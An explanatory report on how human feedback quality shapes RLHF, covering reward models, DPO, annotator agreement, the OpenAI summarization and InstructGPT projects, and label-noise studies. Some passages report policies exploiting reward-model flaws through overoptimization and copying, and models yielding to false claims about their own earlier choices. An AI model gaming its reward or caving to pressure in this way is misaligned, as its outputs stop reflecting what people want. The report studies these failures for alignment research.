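# How the quality of human feedback shapes RLHF, and what good feedback costs

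## How RLHF turns human judgments into model behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it can score any answer. They then train the language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, to produce answers that score highly. The method suits tasks that are hard to specify but fairly easy to judge. For example, most people can say which of two replies helped them more, even though nobody has a formula for a helpful reply.

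The *RLHF Book*, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, cites a 2017 project as the primary reference for RLHF. In that project, people chose between clips of software agents playing Atari games. Researchers began applying the idea to language models in 2019. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. OpenAI used the same methods, with small changes, to train ChatGPT. Annotators preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. Part of that gain came from training on example answers that annotators had written, and a further part came from training on their comparisons between answers.

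### From a choice to a score

RLHF needs a starting model that already answers questions. A language model that has only been pretrained continues text, and may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore first train it on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose a user then asks this model, "Can I freeze cooked rice?", and the model produces two answers. Answer A says yes, and tells the user to cool the rice within an hour, freeze it in portions and reheat it until it steams. Answer B is twice as long and friendlier, but says the rice can cool on the counter overnight. An annotator who knows that bacteria multiply in warm rice chooses A, but one who does not may well choose B. Nothing later in the pipeline will correct that mistake unless the developers have built in a check.

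The prompt, the two answers and the choice together make a preference pair. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. To train it on pairs, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the untrained reward model scores A at 0.1 and B at 0.4, the difference is −0.3, and the formula gives a probability of 0.43 that an annotator prefers A. In this example the annotator did prefer A, so training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make that choice more probable. If the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2 after training on many pairs, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73.

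The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. The more evenly annotators are split, the smaller the gap between the fitted scores. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting gap is about one point; if 95 choose A, it is about three. The labels alone cannot show why a gap is small. A may be slightly better and everyone judged with care, or A may be far better and just over half of the annotators clicked at random. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method, add that the formula in this form assumes that all annotators share a single preference mechanism. Where annotators differ in expertise or values, ignoring those differences can bias the scores.

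Annotators can also rank more than two answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues asked theirs to rank between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together instead.

### From a score to a new policy

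In the next stage, the policy answers prompts that need no human labels. For example, it might answer a question about storing cooked chicken and receive a score of 1.6 from the reward model, when its answers to such a question usually score about 1.0. The training algorithm then makes that answer slightly more likely, and makes answers that score below expectation less likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Over many thousands of updates, the preference for safe and concise advice can extend to many kitchen questions besides those about rice.

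Because the reward model only approximates what annotators want, developers subtract a penalty from its score, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. If the policy is now twenty times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the answer loses 0.3 points, so a score of 1.6 becomes 1.3. A higher strength keeps the policy closer to the starting model but leaves it less room to increase its score. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether the change is good or bad, so it does not stop the policy from exploiting a flaw in the reward model that requires only a small change of style.

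Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. If a policy best balances score against penalty, an answer's reward can be calculated from how much more probable that policy makes it than the starting model did. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives DPO's training rule. For the rice question, DPO raises the probability of A relative to B, measured against the starting model. Liu and colleagues describe DPO as much simpler to implement, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumptions and learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO scores new answers during training.

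Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged, so it needs no further training. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This takes more computation for each reply. A larger n raises the chance of finding an excellent answer, but also the chance of finding one that the reward model scores too highly.

### Measuring agreement

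The simplest measure of consistency between annotators is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two judges choose the same answer. Two people choosing at random between two answers would already agree about half the time, so a rate of 75% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Ann and Ben judge the same 100 comparisons. Both choose the left-hand answer 50 times and both choose the right-hand answer 25 times, so they agree 75% of the time. Ann chooses left 65 times in all and Ben 60 times. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose left in 0.65 × 0.60 = 39% of cases and both choose right in 0.35 × 0.40 = 14%, so chance agreement is 53%. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.47, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect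 agreement.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the annotators who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. They did not report kappa, but it would be about 0.45 if those annotators chose left and right equally often. A separate group, hired without the screening test that the main group had passed, agreed 77.3% of the time. This result counts against using agreement as a measure of quality. Two annotators who always pick the longer answer will agree every time, even when that answer is wrong, and their kappa will be 1 if the left-right order is shuffled.

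### The parts of a feedback system

A feedback system is everything that produces the judgments used in training. Somebody has to make a decision about each part, even if only by default.

| Part | The decision |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Which requests to sample, and which model's answers to compare |
| Instructions | What "better" means, and which quality wins when two of them conflict |
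| Comparison format | A pair or a longer ranking; whether to allow ties, degrees of preference or written reasons |
| Annotators | Whom to hire, with what expertise, training and pay |
| Checks on the work | How many people judge each pair, and how to detect careless or mistaken labels |
| Reward-model tests | Which comparisons to hold back for testing, and when to collect new ones |
| Source of labels | Which comparisons go to people and which to an AI judge |

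These decisions constrain each other. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert argues that the answers should come from the model in training or a close relative of it, because models write differently and labels transfer best between similar ones. Labels on such answers are called on-policy data. But if the answers must come from the current model, annotation cannot start until that model exists, and the annotators must be ready when it does. Lambert describes vendors who schedule their workforce weeks ahead and deliver labels in weekly batches. He adds that more of the data is discarded in the early batches, while buyer and vendor are still working out what they want.

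The answers shown to an annotator also limit what a model can learn from the label. The annotator picks the better answer, but they may all be wrong. If both answers to the rice question had recommended cooling overnight, the annotator's choice would have recorded a preference about tone or length.

### Why the labels matter so much

Annotators see a tiny part of what the policy will write. For InstructGPT, they ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model did all the scoring. The reward model was a fair but far from perfect substitute for the annotators. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time.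 Both rates are close to how often the annotators agreed with each other, so the labels probably account for much of the models' error.

An error rate of that size matters more in training, which searches for high scores, than it would in grading a random sample of answers, where overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel. If twenty answers are equally good and their scores differ only because of the reward model's errors, the top-scoring answer is the one the reward model overrates most. Best-of-n selects that answer directly for each prompt, while reinforcement learning gradually shifts the policy towards the kinds of answer that tend to score highest.

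Collecting more labels averages out random errors, such as the occasional misclick, but not systematic errors, which follow a pattern that persists in further labels of the same kind. Suppose that annotators in a hurry tend to favour answers like B because they are long and friendly. The reward model then gives higher scores to long, friendly answers on every subject, and the policy can raise its score by producing them on every prompt, including prompts where no annotator made the mistake.

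Liu and colleagues also point out that as the policy changes, it starts to write answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data. A reward model that was accurate on the old comparisons may not be accurate on new ones. The typical results are repetitive or long-winded answers that score well but that people dislike. Overoptimization means training so hard against a reward model that the policy's score keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls.

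### Where human labels stand in 2026

Besides human comparisons, rewards now come from AI labels and automatic checking. AI labels are preference labels given by a language model instead of a person. In automatic checking, a program runs the code or compares the final number with the known solution, and rewards the policy if the result is right. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) credits such verifiable rewards with substantial gains in mathematics, logic and code, and contrasts these fields with "fuzzy" tasks that nobody can check easily and objectively. Liu and colleagues conclude that verifiable rewards complement RLHF rather than replace it, since a checker for correct answers does not measure tone, helpfulness or safety. The recipe for DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made verifiable rewards famous, supports this conclusion. According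 to the *RLHF Book*, the last stage of its training combined checkable reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

There is little evidence about how much of the preference data comes from people and how much from AI. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text used to train Claude Opus 5, but that description fits human and AI labels equally well. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi reports from the company's own documentation that the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 was trained with both human and AI feedback, but gives no proportions. Lambert says the balance in the latest models is unknown.

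Open projects are easier to inspect, and many of them buy no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe published in September, takes its reward model from another open project. It draws its training prompts from HH-RLHF, an early public collection of human comparisons, but does not train on the human choices. Any human judgment that reaches the policy comes through the data behind the borrowed reward model. New human datasets do exist, and Lambert names Nvidia's HelpSteer series as the largest recent ones released for models. *RRC* (2026) trained its reward models on 40,500 labelled examples from HelpSteer3, the latest in the series. InstructGPT's annotators ranked answers to a similar number of prompts, 33,000, four years earlier.

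## Three early projects with similar methods and different feedback

InstructGPT was the last of three projects in which OpenAI trained language models on human comparisons between 2019 and 2022. All three used a reward model, PPO and a KL penalty, and several people worked on more than one of them. But the researchers collected feedback in quite different ways, and they wrote about what went wrong in the first project and what they changed in the second. Nobody designed the series as an experiment, so it has to be read as a case history.

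### 2019: models that learned to copy

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Two of the tasks were easy to judge. The model had to continue a passage of fiction either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for these tasks. Annotators preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happy passages and 86% for descriptive ones, and more comparisons made no clear difference. The other two tasks, summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and summarizing Reddit posts, were harder, and the researchers used up to 60,000 comparisons for a model.

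The annotators, who worked for the data-labelling company Scale AI, read a text and picked the best of four summaries. According to their instructions, which were a few lines long, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one included information that was not in the text. The instructions did not mention copying. The researchers also supplied about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves.

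The resulting models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. They copied selectively, skipping greetings and other preamble. Annotators preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the models' summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

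Ziegler and colleagues considered two explanations for the annotators' preference for copied sentences. The first was that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each source, the copying models had been accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for models trained only on example summaries. An annotator who followed the instructions therefore had good reason to prefer the copy. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a short account of the project, the researchers admitted that they had only asked annotators to ensure accuracy. This does not explain why annotators ranked copied sentences above decent human summaries, so the researchers also suspected that annotators looked mainly for copying because it let them get through more work. A copied sentence is quick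 to spot, whereas checking a paraphrase means reading both texts with care.

The agreement rates fit the idea of a shortcut. Two researchers labelled a sample of comparisons that five annotators had also judged. With four options, chance agreement is 25%. On happy continuations, an annotator agreed with a researcher 44% of the time and with another annotator 38%. On Reddit summaries, the rates were 38% with a researcher and 46% with another annotator. (The paper's main text gives 46% as the rate between annotators and researchers, but a table in its appendix gives it as the rate between annotators.) A shared habit of rewarding copies would produce this pattern, because it would make annotators agree more with each other but not with the researchers. The margins of error are wide enough that the pattern could also be chance.

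The researchers did not catch the problem in time, and they blamed this partly on how they collected the labels. They gathered labels continuously while the policy was training so that annotators would judge recent answers. Scale tested its freelancers with gold questions, comparisons with known answers that were mixed into the ordinary work. But most of the known answers came from a few trusted annotators who had learned the task from the same instructions, so a freelancer who rewarded copying might well have passed. The gold questions also used summaries from the original model, so they looked less like the real work as the policy changed. By the time a check exposed a poor annotator, some of that person's labels might already have gone into the reward model.

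Annotators also had no way to warn the researchers when training went wrong. In one of the style experiments, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, and the policy learned to write sexually explicit text, which the researchers had told annotators to rate very low. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested giving every annotator a way to stop a training run. Overall, they concluded that data quality had been "the limiting factor", and they planned to collect labels in batches next time.

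### 2020: closer work with annotators

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts. They counted a summary as good if they judged it good themselves, and hired annotators because they could not make enough comparisons on their own. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this arrangement "extension", in which annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them whenever they disagree. If annotators have this role, agreement with the researchers is the natural measure of a label's quality, though it cannot show whether the researchers' own judgment is good.

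This time the researchers first judged many summaries, discussed their disagreements with a few early hires, and drafted instructions for a larger group. They recruited through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New annotators did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and after some of these they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only people who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement stayed on. They were paid by the hour rather than per comparison, which removed one reason to take shortcuts.

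The annotators worked on a website the researchers had built. Before reading a post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knows the story tends to miss. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point confidence scale. Between 10% and 20% of each person's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see where annotators differed and show them those cases. The researchers and annotators kept in touch through a chat room, office hours and occasional video calls. Labels arrived in large batches between rounds of training, which left time for checking, and the researchers dismissed the weakest performers.

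Annotators now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error. The 77% comes from summaries by a single model, for which the researchers had labelled the most comparisons; the estimate for the whole training set is 73%. These rates cannot be set directly against those of 2019, because chance agreement is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Applying the kappa formula with those chance levels makes them roughly comparable:

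| Agreement beyond chance on Reddit summaries | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Between two researchers | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Between an annotator and a researcher | 0.17 | 0.54 (0.46 for the whole training set) |
| Between two annotators | 0.28 | 0.44 |

The researchers agreed with each other about as often in both projects, so the task had probably not become much easier. The annotators' judgments had barely matched the researchers' in 2019, but now the annotators agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

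Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback to the human-written ones in 61% of comparisons. A model ten times larger, trained only on example summaries, had a win rate of 43%. The policies had learned to write longer summaries, which accounted for part of their advantage. After the researchers controlled for length, the win rate of their 6.7-billion-parameter policy fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. The same policy summarized news almost as well as a model of equal size trained on news summaries, although it had not been trained on any.

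The copying models of 2019 beat the human summaries of Reddit posts 96% of the time, so by win rate alone the project with the worse feedback looks better. Ziegler and colleagues had warned that a test using the same pool of annotators as the training shows little more than that the model has learned to please them. The lower 2020 figure is more believable because there is separate evidence that the annotators' judgments matched the researchers'.

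Careful collection of feedback did not remove every systematic error. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit shortened the summary, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

The process took thousands of hours of annotators' time, a good deal of the researchers' own, and about 320 GPU-days to train the larger policy with reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore could not also collect an equivalent set of high-quality example summaries, so the supervised model used for comparison learned from summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. It remains unclear how much of the feedback-trained model's advantage came from learning from comparisons, and how much from the hours of careful human work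 behind its data.

### 2022: InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the approach from summaries to almost anything that OpenAI's customers typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out models. Nearly half of these prompts asked for open-ended writing. The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale, using a screening test that measured how well applicants recognized and responded to sensitive prompts, and how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. As in 2020, the researchers gave the contractors training, detailed instructions and a chat room. They kept the group small because it is easier to stay in close contact with a few full-time workers. To save money, they had most comparisons judged only once.

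The training set of example answers covered about 13,000 prompts, fewer than half as many as the ranking set. Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT, which is the same size as GPT-3, 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the desired behaviour, so part of the gap came from GPT-3 producing the wrong kind of text without them. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

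It is hard to tell what the screening test contributed. The unscreened annotators agreed with each other more often than the screened annotators did, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group. This is some evidence that the results generalize beyond 40 people, but no evidence that screening improved the labels.

Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the instructions given to annotators. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight. The researchers suspected that they had caused this hedging by telling annotators to reward humility about uncertain matters. In 2019, a similarly reasonable instruction about accuracy had also produced unwanted behaviour.

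Training the largest version of GPT-3 on example answers and then with reinforcement learning took 1.8% as much compute as pretraining it. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion calculations per second sustained for a day), training on example answers took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that data collection and experimental runs also cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had, but they gave no amount for wages.

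They concluded from these results that, "right now", spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution". The evidence supports this for a developer deciding whether to use RLHF at all. It compares a model trained with RLHF to one trained without it, so it cannot show what a developer who already uses RLHF would gain by spending more. This report's argument is about that gain, and it depends on current costs. The evidence also doesn't compare careful feedback with careless feedback, since InstructGPT had no careless version.

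### How much of the improvement came from the feedback

The feedback was only one of several things that changed between projects.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest policy | 774 million parameters | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| Usual starting point for reinforcement learning | Pretrained model | Model trained on Reddit summaries | Model trained on annotators' example answers |
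| Each judgment | Best of four | Better of two | Ranking of four to nine |
| Amount of feedback | Up to 60,000 judgments | About 65,000 judgments | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |
| Contact with annotators | Through Scale | Direct | Direct |

The table shows that more labels don't explain the improvement from 2019 to 2020. The number of labels hardly changed, and each 2019 label carried more information because it was a choice among four summaries rather than two.

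The case that better collection produced better labels is fairly strong, because the agreement rates describe the labels themselves and do not depend on how well any model was trained. A second comparison, which also involves no trained model, supports this. In 2019, annotators preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the author's own summary 97% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues later found that such copying did poorly on Reddit posts. However, they had already filtered out very short and otherwise poor summaries, which would have helped the human-written summaries in the comparison.

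On news, the better-trained annotators of 2020 still preferred an article's first three sentences to the human summary. The researchers reviewed 143 of these judgments and generally agreed with them. In the 20 cases where annotators most strongly preferred the copied sentences, 13 of the human summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. So some of the preference for copying that looked like a shortcut in 2019 may have been sound judgment about bad summaries.

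It is much harder to show that better labels produced the better policies. In 2019 the researchers also tried starting reinforcement learning from a model trained on example summaries, as Stiennon and colleagues did a year later. On Reddit posts, that version copied whole sentences only 6% of the time, with the same annotators and instructions. So the new starting point could account for much of the drop in copying. The 2019 version paraphrased badly, with only 11 of 30 summaries free of unsupported claims, but a larger model might have fixed that without better labels.

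Model size can also account for part of the reward model's gain. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of labels raised it by 1.1. Going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters is about three doublings, so at those rates size alone would add five or six points, about as much as using thirty times as many labels.

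In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out low-confidence labels, and then leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the others. Neither helped, and filtering generally made the reward model less accurate, which counts against strict quality control. A likely reason is that the errors annotators still made after their training were mostly random, so even a doubtful label carried some information. If so, the useful quality control had happened earlier, when the researchers corrected habits that many annotators shared.

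For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 with the same method on different data. One version used their 13,000 prompts with example answers, and two others each used about a million examples from a public collection, either FLAN or T0. Annotators preferred the model trained on the small set about 70% of the time against the FLAN model and 73% against the T0 model. But the test prompts came from the same customer tool as most of the small set. The result therefore supports using data that resembles the intended use, but doesn't show how accurate the labels need to be. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect the labels and, through them, the trained model. Measuring how label errors affect the model requires controlled tests, in which researchers add errors to the labels and keep everything else fixed.

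## How accurate the labels need to be

Several groups have run such tests since 2024, and their main results conflict. The conflict is easier to judge once we know how a wrong label changes a reward model's scores.

### What a wrong label does to a score

If 80% of careful annotators would choose answer A to the earlier question about freezing rice, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. If annotators then record the wrong answer in a random one out of five comparisons, whichever answer they prefer, 64% of the labels come from annotators who prefer A and record it correctly (0.80 × 0.80), and 4% come from annotators who prefer B but click on A (0.20 × 0.20). The labels therefore show A winning 68% of the time, and the fitted gap falls to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75.

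Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, start from the general form of this calculation:

observed share = (1 − e) × true share + e × (1 − true share)

Here e is the error rate. As long as e is below 50%, the formula moves every share towards one half without crossing it, so A stays ahead of B and a reward model trained on enough labels still ranks them correctly. Clear preferences shrink the most. If everybody prefers A, a 20% error rate makes the labels show an 80–20 split, the same split that error-free labels would show if only 80% of people preferred A.

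The effect on the policy depends on how developers use the scores. Best-of-n selection uses only their order, so smaller gaps alone do not change which answer it picks. Reinforcement learning weighs the scores against the KL penalty, so the size of the gaps matters. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the policy that best balances score and penalty multiplies the starting odds of A over B by 16 when the gap between their scores is 1.39, but only by 4.5 when it is 0.75. Developers can partly compensate by lowering the penalty if they know the gaps have shrunk.

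Random errors also raise the number of labels needed to identify the better answer. For a close comparison, that number grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. Compared with error-free labeling, it takes 2.8 times as many labels at a 20% error rate, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%. With a fixed dataset, random errors should therefore do little harm at first, but the harm should rise steeply as the error rate approaches 50%.

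Systematic error can change which answer the reward model ranks higher. Suppose that annotators always choose the longer answer when they prefer it, but also choose it 40% of the time when they prefer the shorter one. Answer A is shorter, so its share falls from 80% to 48% (0.80 × 0.60), and the reward model learns to rank B above it. When the longer answer is better, the same bias exaggerates its lead.

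| Careful annotators would split 80–20 | Share choosing the better answer | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 80% | 1.39 |
| Random errors in 20% of labels | 68% | 0.75 |
| Length habit, better answer is shorter | 48% | −0.08 |
| Length habit, better answer is longer | 88% | 1.99 |

If the better answer is the shorter one in half the pairs, the length habit changes 20% of all labels, the same share as the random errors. When the better answer gets 48% of the labels, the result is hard to tell from a tie with 1,000 labels, but 100,000 labels give the reward model overwhelming evidence for the wrong order.

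### Two results that seem to conflict

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance did not suffer until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels, but their figures show some loss at 30%. The models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90%. These percentages understate the loss, because random guessing is right half the time. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it, and a model that keeps 78.9% is right only 55% of the time.

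Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) reported in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that raising the label error rate by 10 percentage points can lower the win rate by 30 points. They used DPO to train policies with 770 million parameters on summarization and dialogue. They treated the preferences of a reward model with 11 billion parameters as correct, used it to label the pairs, and then corrupted some of the labels. To measure the win rate, the same reward model compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's.

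The loss of 20 to 30 points occurred only when the error rate was already above 40%. Below 30%, ten more points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Even at 45% error, the trained policy beat the starting model more than half the time. This matches the mild, then steep decline expected from the arithmetic, so the two studies' results conflict much less than their conclusions do.

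The studies' different measures explain part of the remaining difference between their results. Accuracy records only which answer scores higher. Shen and colleagues found that as they flipped more labels, the reward model's predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5, mostly without crossing it. This change barely affects accuracy, but it may affect the policy trained on those scores. Shen and colleagues also tested their models on human labels that contained errors, which lowers measured accuracy at every flip rate and makes the differences between flip rates look smaller. Gao and colleagues' labels had no errors at the start, because the judge itself had supplied them.

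Wang, Liu and colleagues tested both methods with the same random flips, using models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on dialogue and summarization. GPT-5 compared the resulting answers with the starting model's. Averaged over the four combinations of model and task, best-of-20 selection with an ordinary reward model had a win rate of 76.0% with no added flips, 71.6% with 20% of labels flipped and 61.5% with 40%. DPO's win rate fell from 76.7% to 69.7% and then 59.7%. So an error rate that barely changes a reward model's accuracy can still lower the win rate by several points. The datasets already contained errors, so the true error rates were higher than the flip rates.

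### Wu's test of annotators and reward models

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) first tested how firmly people hold the preferences they record. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies, each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected answer and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice.

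Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and accepted the other 91%. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and the rate is close to the 87% found in the original experiments, where people chose between photographs of faces. One participant picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

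This does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the participants had already made their choices and an ordinary labelling platform would have stored them correctly. The page also hid the second answer, so participants needed memory as well as a stable preference to notice a swap. In about a third of the swapped trials, the reason a participant gave matched the original choice, and only 21% of the reasons clearly drew on the substituted answer. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, mostly when asked afterwards. Showing people the same pair twice would test stability directly, but Wu leaves that for later work. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and that is a more worrying figure for label quality.

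Replacing people with language models did not clearly solve the problem. Wu told fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected him, and the other six accepted the claim in 4% to 33% of trials. When he instead urged the models to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. However, there is no reason for an automated labelling system to dispute its judge's choices, so this test too shows a weakness without measuring how often the labels are wrong.

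Wu then trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped at random. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. Flipping half the labels, which removes all their information, lowered its accuracy by 17.4 points, so a loss of 4.5 points is about a quarter of what the model had gained over guessing. Wu's description of accuracy as virtually unchanged understates that loss.

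The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank faster. It halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula explains some of this, since it predicts that for most pairs the gap will halve when between 15% and 25% of the labels are wrong. A halved gap does little harm by itself if the model still ranks the answers in the same order, but with 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model changed its choice on 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy barely changed because nearly as many of those changes were improvements as mistakes.

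Randomly flipping labels also made the reward model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 without added flips to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. Shrinking every score in proportion would not have changed the correlation, so the model seems to have lost finer distinctions of quality sooner than its simple preference for long answers. Random errors in the labels can therefore leave a systematic error in the reward model.

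Finally, Wu tested how flipped labels affect the answers a reward model selects. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from groups of up to 64. The reward model trained without added flips then scored the selected answers. Selection improved these scores less as the flip rate rose, and not at all when half the labels were flipped. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it chose from more answers, which is expected because the highest of 64 scores is never lower than the first.

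The main weakness of this test is the judge, a reward model trained on the same data, with the same existing errors and some of the same bias toward longer answers. It also judged its own picks in the condition without added flips, which guaranteed that condition a good result. The test measures how far corruption moves a reward model from its uncorrupted version, but not how much worse people would find the answers. It also involved no reinforcement learning.

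### Errors that follow a pattern

Wu also tested reversing the labels on selected pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest score gaps left most of the signal intact, while reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. He argues that a reward model learns most from close pairs. These were also the pairs on which language models were most easily persuaded that they had chosen the other answer.

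Gao and colleagues found no such difference. At the same overall error rate, uniform random flips did about as much harm as two kinds of error that fall mainly on close pairs. Their close pairs were wrong at most about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every one. Reversing every label trains the model to prefer the worse response, rather than just depriving it of information as labels wrong half the time would, and this may explain why Wu's close pairs did so much damage. It does not explain why reversing the clearest pairs did so little, even though the training rule makes its largest corrections where a label contradicts a confident prediction. Wu's experiment should be repeated before anyone bases a quality standard on it.

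*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) made the errors depend on the content of the answers, such as their length and how predictable their wording was. A small model scored each pair on these features, and the researchers flipped every label whose score passed a threshold, which reversed whole classes of comparisons. They trained a 1-billion-parameter policy with DPO. On a version of HH-RLHF in which good and bad answers differ sharply, flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 93.5%. The win rate against the starting model fell from 87% to 34%, so training made the policy worse.

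A 10% error rate is low for human feedback, and Wang, Liu and colleagues lost only a few points when they randomly flipped 20% of labels. But the result varies with the data. On UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-labelled answers, the same treatment reduced the win rate from 67% to 60% with 10% flipped and to 56% with 20%. With 40% flipped, the win rate rose back to about 64%, even though accuracy had fallen almost to chance. Patterned errors can do great damage at a low overall rate, but nobody can yet predict how much from that rate.

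### Repairing labels after collection

The simplest fix is to delete doubtful labels. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs where the gap between the judge's scores implied a confident preference. When errors fell mainly on close pairs, a moderate threshold improved the policy at every error rate, even though it discarded more than half the data. When errors were uniformly random, filtering did not help, because the remaining labels were wrong just as often. This is consistent with Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who found that filtering their carefully collected labels usually made their reward model less accurate. Gao and colleagues took their confidence values from the model that defined the right answers, which real projects cannot do.

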